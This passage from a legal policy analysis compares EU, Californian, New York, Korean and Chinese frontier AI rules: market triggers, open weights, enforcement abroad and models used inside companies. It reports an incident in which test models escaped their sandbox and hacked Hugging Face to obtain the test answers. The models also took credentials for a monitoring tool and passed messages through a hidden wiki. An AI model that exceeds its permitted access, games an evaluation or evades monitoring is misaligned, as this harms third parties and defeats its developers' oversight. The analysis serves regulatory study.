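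The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the cost fell mainly on farmers who could not vote in California. The producers wanted a near-automatic rule against state laws that in practice control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the Court held that the earlier cases were mainly about laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders.

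The producers also argued that the law's burden on national trade outweighed its benefits to California. The Court rejected that argument five to four, but six justices accepted that courts can still weigh burdens against benefits in cases of this kind. The Court also left open the possibility of striking down a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state.

A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Ohio, but a developer trains one model for every state, so New York's rules about that model can affect customers everywhere. This difference helps the companies' case. However, frontier developers mostly have to write documents and follow their own promises, which is a light burden compared with the barns pork producers had to rebuild. Neither California nor New York favours local companies, and California's law applies most heavily to developers based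 there. The present laws would therefore probably survive a challenge of this kind.

The changes that California's advisers proposed in November would be easier to challenge. If California officials ordered a company in Seattle to shut down a model running in Texas, the company could plausibly argue that California was directly regulating conduct in other states. A federal law that pre-empted the state rules would make the question irrelevant.

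### Late and withheld releases

A developer can avoid a market-based duty by staying out of the market. Companies have repeatedly delayed AI products in the EU or not released them there, but the documented reasons mostly concern other laws.

In June 2026 Apple withheld its new AI version of Siri from iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no date for its arrival. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Apple, regulators had rejected all its proposals under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main concern was the use of Europeans' personal data for training. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews,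 2026) covers a study that also links slower releases to data protection rules.

Sometimes the obstacle is in the developer's own country. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU had to wait about three months. The United States had imposed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, so the delay should not be blamed on the AI Act. Ha Jung-woo, a senior Korean AI official, warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026).

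These cases are weak evidence that the AI Act keeps frontier models out of Europe, but better evidence that companies will delay a release when they find a rule costly or unclear. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so the Act's effect on releases may still grow.

Keeping an unsafe model off the market also protects people less than keeping an unsafe car off it. A car that nobody imports stays abroad, but someone in another country can use a model to attack a European hospital. Australia had a related problem in September, when OpenAI told the government that one of the company's agents had broken into a government website. That could happen even if OpenAI had no customers in Australia. The government has since announced plans for compulsory independent evaluations and incident reports, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026). These duties would also depend on a market trigger,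 since they would apply to frontier companies that want to do business in Australia.

### Weights that anyone can download

Market triggers are hardest to apply to open-weight models. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market when its developer first uploads it to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission made all its examples specific to the EU, which reinforces the territorial limit. But Europeans can usually download from a repository in California as easily as Americans can, and the guidelines don't explain when such an upload is outside the EU market.

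Some developers try to exclude the EU through their licences. Meta's licence for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though both could use products that others had built on the models. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, an open video model, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

A licence of this kind may well meet the Commission's requirement that the developer exclude the EU clearly and unequivocally, but it does not stop people there from downloading the model. If a company in Lyon ignored the licence and built a product on the example model, it would probably become the model's provider and would then have to assess the risks of a model whose training it never saw. If a private individual ran the model at home, no provider would have to assess the model's risks.

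An order against the developer may not help either. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to limit its use of Italians' data, after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become a global default. Companies may follow one strict standard everywhere because making a separate product for Europe costs more, though this depends on how easily they can divide their product between markets. Governments may also copy the EU's laws.

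The model itself is hard to split by market. The example developer trains it once, and would gain little from limiting its tests for biological weapons knowledge to the version it sells in Germany. If it runs those tests to satisfy the EU code, customers in Brazil benefit too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the code, so this applies to many frontier models.

Developers can treat Europe separately in other respects. A developer can switch off access country by country and choose a later release date for Europe. It gives its model report to the AI Office and doesn't have to show the full text to anyone else. It is also unclear how far the EU's code has shaped what American developers do, because the leading ones published safety frameworks before the code existed, and some of the influence ran from them to the code.

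Other governments seem so far to have adopted the EU's way of reaching foreign companies more than its rules for frontier models. Eichen describes Korea's law as following the EU's and Colorado's. The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* notes that the Korean law, like the EU's, reaches foreign companies and requires a local representative, but has lower fines and no equivalent of the EU's mandatory conformity checks on high-risk AI. For the largest models, Korea chose the American compute threshold over the EU's, and New York and Illinois copied California.

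### Enforcing early duties from a distance

Suppose the Guangzhou company trains the example model, plans to sell it in Europe in August 2027 and doesn't send the notice due on 1 February. It has no European office or customers. The Commission can't see its chips and may learn about the model only when it goes on sale. Under the guidelines, the Commission can then designate the model as a systemic risk and fine the company for the missing notice. If the company cancels its European launch in July, officials would struggle to prove that it ever had to send one.

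Fines are also hard to collect abroad, because courts generally do not enforce another country's regulatory penalties. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in the EU and argued that European law did not apply to it. The authorities had little to seize and no European sales to restrict.

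A developer with European customers has much more to lose. Suppose it earns $2 billion a year, $400 million of it in the EU. The maximum fine would be $60 million, but an order keeping all its models off the market for two months would cost it about $67 million in sales. That threat can make a company send its notice in February, even though the Commission could do little to the company's servers.

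The EU would need a company's cooperation, or help from the company's home government, for anything more intrusive than a notice, such as an inspection during training. California can more easily investigate developers based in the state. Its Attorney General could subpoena OpenAI over what happened during testing, whether or not the models involved were on sale.

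## Models used inside the company before release

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. No frontier AI law required OpenAI to stop the test, and it is doubtful whether any required the company to report the breach.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. The models were supposed to work without open internet access, but they got around that restriction, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

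The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and a more capable prototype. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the prototype was for internal research only and that the company had since deactivated and encrypted it.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with its public models or data (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

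| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models in testing reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| About 11 to 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it |
| 31 July | European Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI |
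| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, which reveals the warnings in May and June |

Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI said in its July statement that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that the company did not know about the attack until Hugging Face wrote about it. Both accounts could be partly true, because the technical report shows that staff had noticed escapes weeks earlier without realising what they would lead to.

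Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the breach by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. OpenAI did inform the AI Office (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), but the date does not seem to be public. The first public sign of contact came ten days after the blog post, when officials told Reuters about talks with the company (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

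### The breach under each law

The table treats the New York and Illinois laws as if they had been fully in force in July 2026.

| Law | Duty to assess the risk beforehand | Duty to report | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably for Sol, probably not for the prototype | Disputed | Only if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable |
| California | As far as OpenAI's own framework required | No, according to the state | Only if OpenAI's own framework required it |
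| New York and Illinois | As far as OpenAI's own framework required | Probably not | Only if OpenAI's own framework required it |
| South Korea | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| China | No | No | No |

California's law clearly covered OpenAI, the only publicly known large frontier developer in January 2026 according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It is less certain whether OpenAI's framework had to cover the prototype, because the company does not appear to have disclosed how much compute it used to train the model.

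Nobody was hurt, so the breach could only have been reportable in California as a case of a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that it qualified. The models may have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and cheating, or they may have used every means available without hiding it. The lack of injuries and the limited financial damage also make it hard to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

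Arnold and Llerena wrote before the technical report came out. According to Constantin, the report showed that the agents had also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the June alert. Obtaining credentials is not deception, but an investigator would want to know whether the agents used them to hide anything.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. Even New York's strict law of December 2025 would probably not have stopped the test, because it did not count evaluation as deployment. In Illinois, an auditor could later have checked whether OpenAI followed its framework when it handled the June alert.

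In Europe, the answer may differ for the two models. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had to assess its risks and report serious incidents involving it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI called the prototype chiefly responsible for the breach, but the prototype is a much harder case for the Commission. The Commission's argument that the Act applies during training and testing depends on the developer planning to sell the model, so a developer could keep its most capable model outside the Act by deciding never to sell it.

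Experts disagree about whether the breach had to be reported. Herbosch argues that it did but that future breaches may not. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before placement on the market. The Commission could not have enforced the duty in July anyway, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

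OpenAI's later conduct has not settled the question. It filed a report with the Commission after its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when it received the report. In another case, RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI and Anthropic also volunteered documents about the summer's breaches, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

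In January South Korea's government thought that no model qualified for its safety duties, and China's filing rules cover only public services.

### Does internal use count as market placement in the EU?

The breach happened during a test, but staff also use unreleased models for ordinary work. Whether the AI Act covers that use depends on its distinction between models and systems. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to someone in the EU. An AI system, the product built around a model, can also be "put into service", which the Act defines to include supplying the system for the company's own use in the EU.

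Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital also contains the exception for purely internal processes, and it provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

Suppose the example developer has engineers in Dublin, and on 10 June 2027 they start using the example model in an in-house programming tool. On the broad reading, the developer has put a system into service for its own use in the EU, so the model counts as on the market 70 days before its release. The model report and the public summary of training content are due on 10 June, and the full risk assessment must be complete before then. Post-training ends on 10 June, so if the developer follows the EU code and tests the finished model for 20 business days, the engineers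 can't start before 8 July.

The recital's sentence about systemic risk supports this reading, because a model used in-house can be as dangerous as one on sale. However, a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out. The legislature included own use in the definition for systems but not in the one for models, and supplying something normally involves two parties. The "relevant obligations" may be only those that apply once a model is on the market. It would also be odd to make a company publish a training summary for a model that the public has never heard of.

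Legal researchers have not settled whether in-house use can end the research exclusion. Apollo Research thinks it can, which fits the broad reading. Kwon and Casper (2026) describe three gaps: the scope of the law is uncertain, an assessment made at one moment misses later changes to an internal model, and regulators know far less than companies do.

The broad reading is plausible for a tool that staff in Europe use every day, but it would achieve little. The example developer could bar its Dublin engineers from using the model until August while colleagues in California used it. The broad reading also would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because pre-market testing has its own exclusion.

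### How well California's internal-use duties work

SB 53 was the first of the three state laws to deal with internal use directly, through the developer's framework and regular summaries of its risk assessments.

If OpenAI reported at the end of each quarter, a summary was due on 30 June 2026, three days after the monitoring alert. That summary did not have to mention the alert, because the alert was not an assessment of catastrophic risk. The next summary was due on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI told the public about the breach. The law also does not define internal use, so a company could argue that testing a model's hacking skills is not "use".

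A company that assesses its models carefully has more to report than one that does not. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it less thoroughly. California's framework requirement reduces this danger only if the framework is specific.

It is also unclear what the state could do with a worrying summary. LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws limit who officials can share internal-use assessments with, even though federal agencies are better placed to judge threats to national security.

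Employees could fill some of the gaps by reporting problems. But California's whistleblower rules do not protect contractors, and LawAI notes that AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. The people running a risky test may therefore have the least protection if they report it. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

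The duties still have some value. A developer can be fined for breaking a promise to contain its tests, and officials who have read its earlier summaries can ask better questions after an incident. The duties would be more useful if the law required each summary to list the models in internal use, what they can access and any escapes, even when the company has made no formal assessment. The law could also require the first summary on a new model before staff begin using it. For the example model, that would move the deadline for the first summary from 30 June to 9 June 2027.

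### Arguments for duties before release

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two dangers that can arise without any outside customers, so a duty that applies at release would address them too late. In one, a company uses a model with unintended goals in its own AI research, and the model influences later systems. In the other, a small group gains great power by using advanced AI in secret.

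Arnold and Llerena argue that developers will usually be the first and most skilled users of their own models, and that the models they keep in-house will tend to be more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards. The difference may grow as AI speeds up the companies' research. Officials who see only released models would then know less and less about what AI can do.

The Hugging Face breach supports the case for starting assessments at training. According to Constantin, OpenAI's technical report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Part of the problem therefore existed before the test. An assessment that began at internal use might still have found the behaviour, but only after it had formed.

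The incident also shows what an early report could have achieved. OpenAI staff saw models reach the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. If the company had been required to report every escape within 72 hours, officials would have known by early June. They might have done nothing, but OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why the test was continuing. The alert on 27 June would then have led to a second report instead of a decision by the staff on call.

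### Arguments against them

Duties that apply before release could slow research, especially if every version that engineers try and discard needs its own report. Safety measures slow research too. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter controls after the breach came "at the cost of research velocity", but it evidently thought they were worth the delay, at least for a while.

A heavier burden on testing could also make models less safe. OpenAI was running the kind of evaluation that regulators want, and switching off safeguards is often the only way to find out the most harmful things a model can do. If every such test required a filing, a company might run fewer. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by regulating how companies contain and monitor tests, without requiring permission to run them.

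Companies also worry about secrecy, because a report on an unreleased model may contain trade secrets or details of unfixed software flaws, and a government office holding many such reports would attract spies. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give the reports strong confidentiality protections and let companies combine and anonymise some of them. Anonymised reports would work for tracking trends, but officials who don't know which company is running a particular test can't ask it to stop.

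The evidence is weaker early in development, and experts can misread it. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert and decided the test could continue. A California or EU official reading a short summary weeks later would probably not have done better. This is a serious objection to having officials judge unfinished models, but not to a rule that a test must stop automatically when a model reaches a system it was not supposed to reach.

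Checking compliance may be the hardest problem, because even the company may miss many incidents. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts before outside researchers found them. Küsters points out that a company that can detect misbehaviour in one agent's record can't necessarily raise useful alerts across millions of records. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a reporting duty needs a minimum standard for monitoring.

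Regulators have some ways to compensate. The Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Soares reports that it has also proposed 38 more staff for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

### Current proposals

The most ambitious proposal comes from California's advisers, who in November recommended independent testing at every stage, including training. OpenAI voluntarily offered something similar in September, when it said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for their access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Until it sets those terms, nobody can tell how much the groups will see or whether they could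 publish a result the company disliked.

Arnold and Llerena propose regular reports on unreleased models, which avoid the rush to finish an assessment just before a release. After an incident, a company would send a simple notice first and the details later if writing a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. Agencies would have limited power to adjust the rules as they learned which events matter, and could investigate serious cases.

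Apollo directs its recommendations mainly at the company, which would set rules on who may use an internal model and for what, have a board oversee that use, agree on emergency plans with the government, and share selected information with officials. These measures need little outside expertise, but they depend heavily on the company's willingness to restrain itself.

For the example model, the proposals would first apply on these dates, assuming quarterly reports under Arnold and Llerena's scheme:

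| Proposal | First date for the example model |
|---|---|
| Independent testing at every stage | From 1 February 2027, when training starts |
| Regular reports on unreleased models | 31 March 2027, during the main training run |
| Rules and oversight for internal use | By 10 June 2027, when staff start using the model |

European politicians are also discussing another approach, which is to make companies liable for the harm their models cause. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to claim damages. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei talked to Jahangir (2026) about the case for a new European effort. Liability can apply to harm at any stage of a model's life, so a court would not have to decide when the model reached the market. It also gives companies a financial reason to contain their tests, even if no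 one inspects them. But it works only if the victim can find out whose model did the damage, and Hugging Face did not know that when it disclosed the attack.
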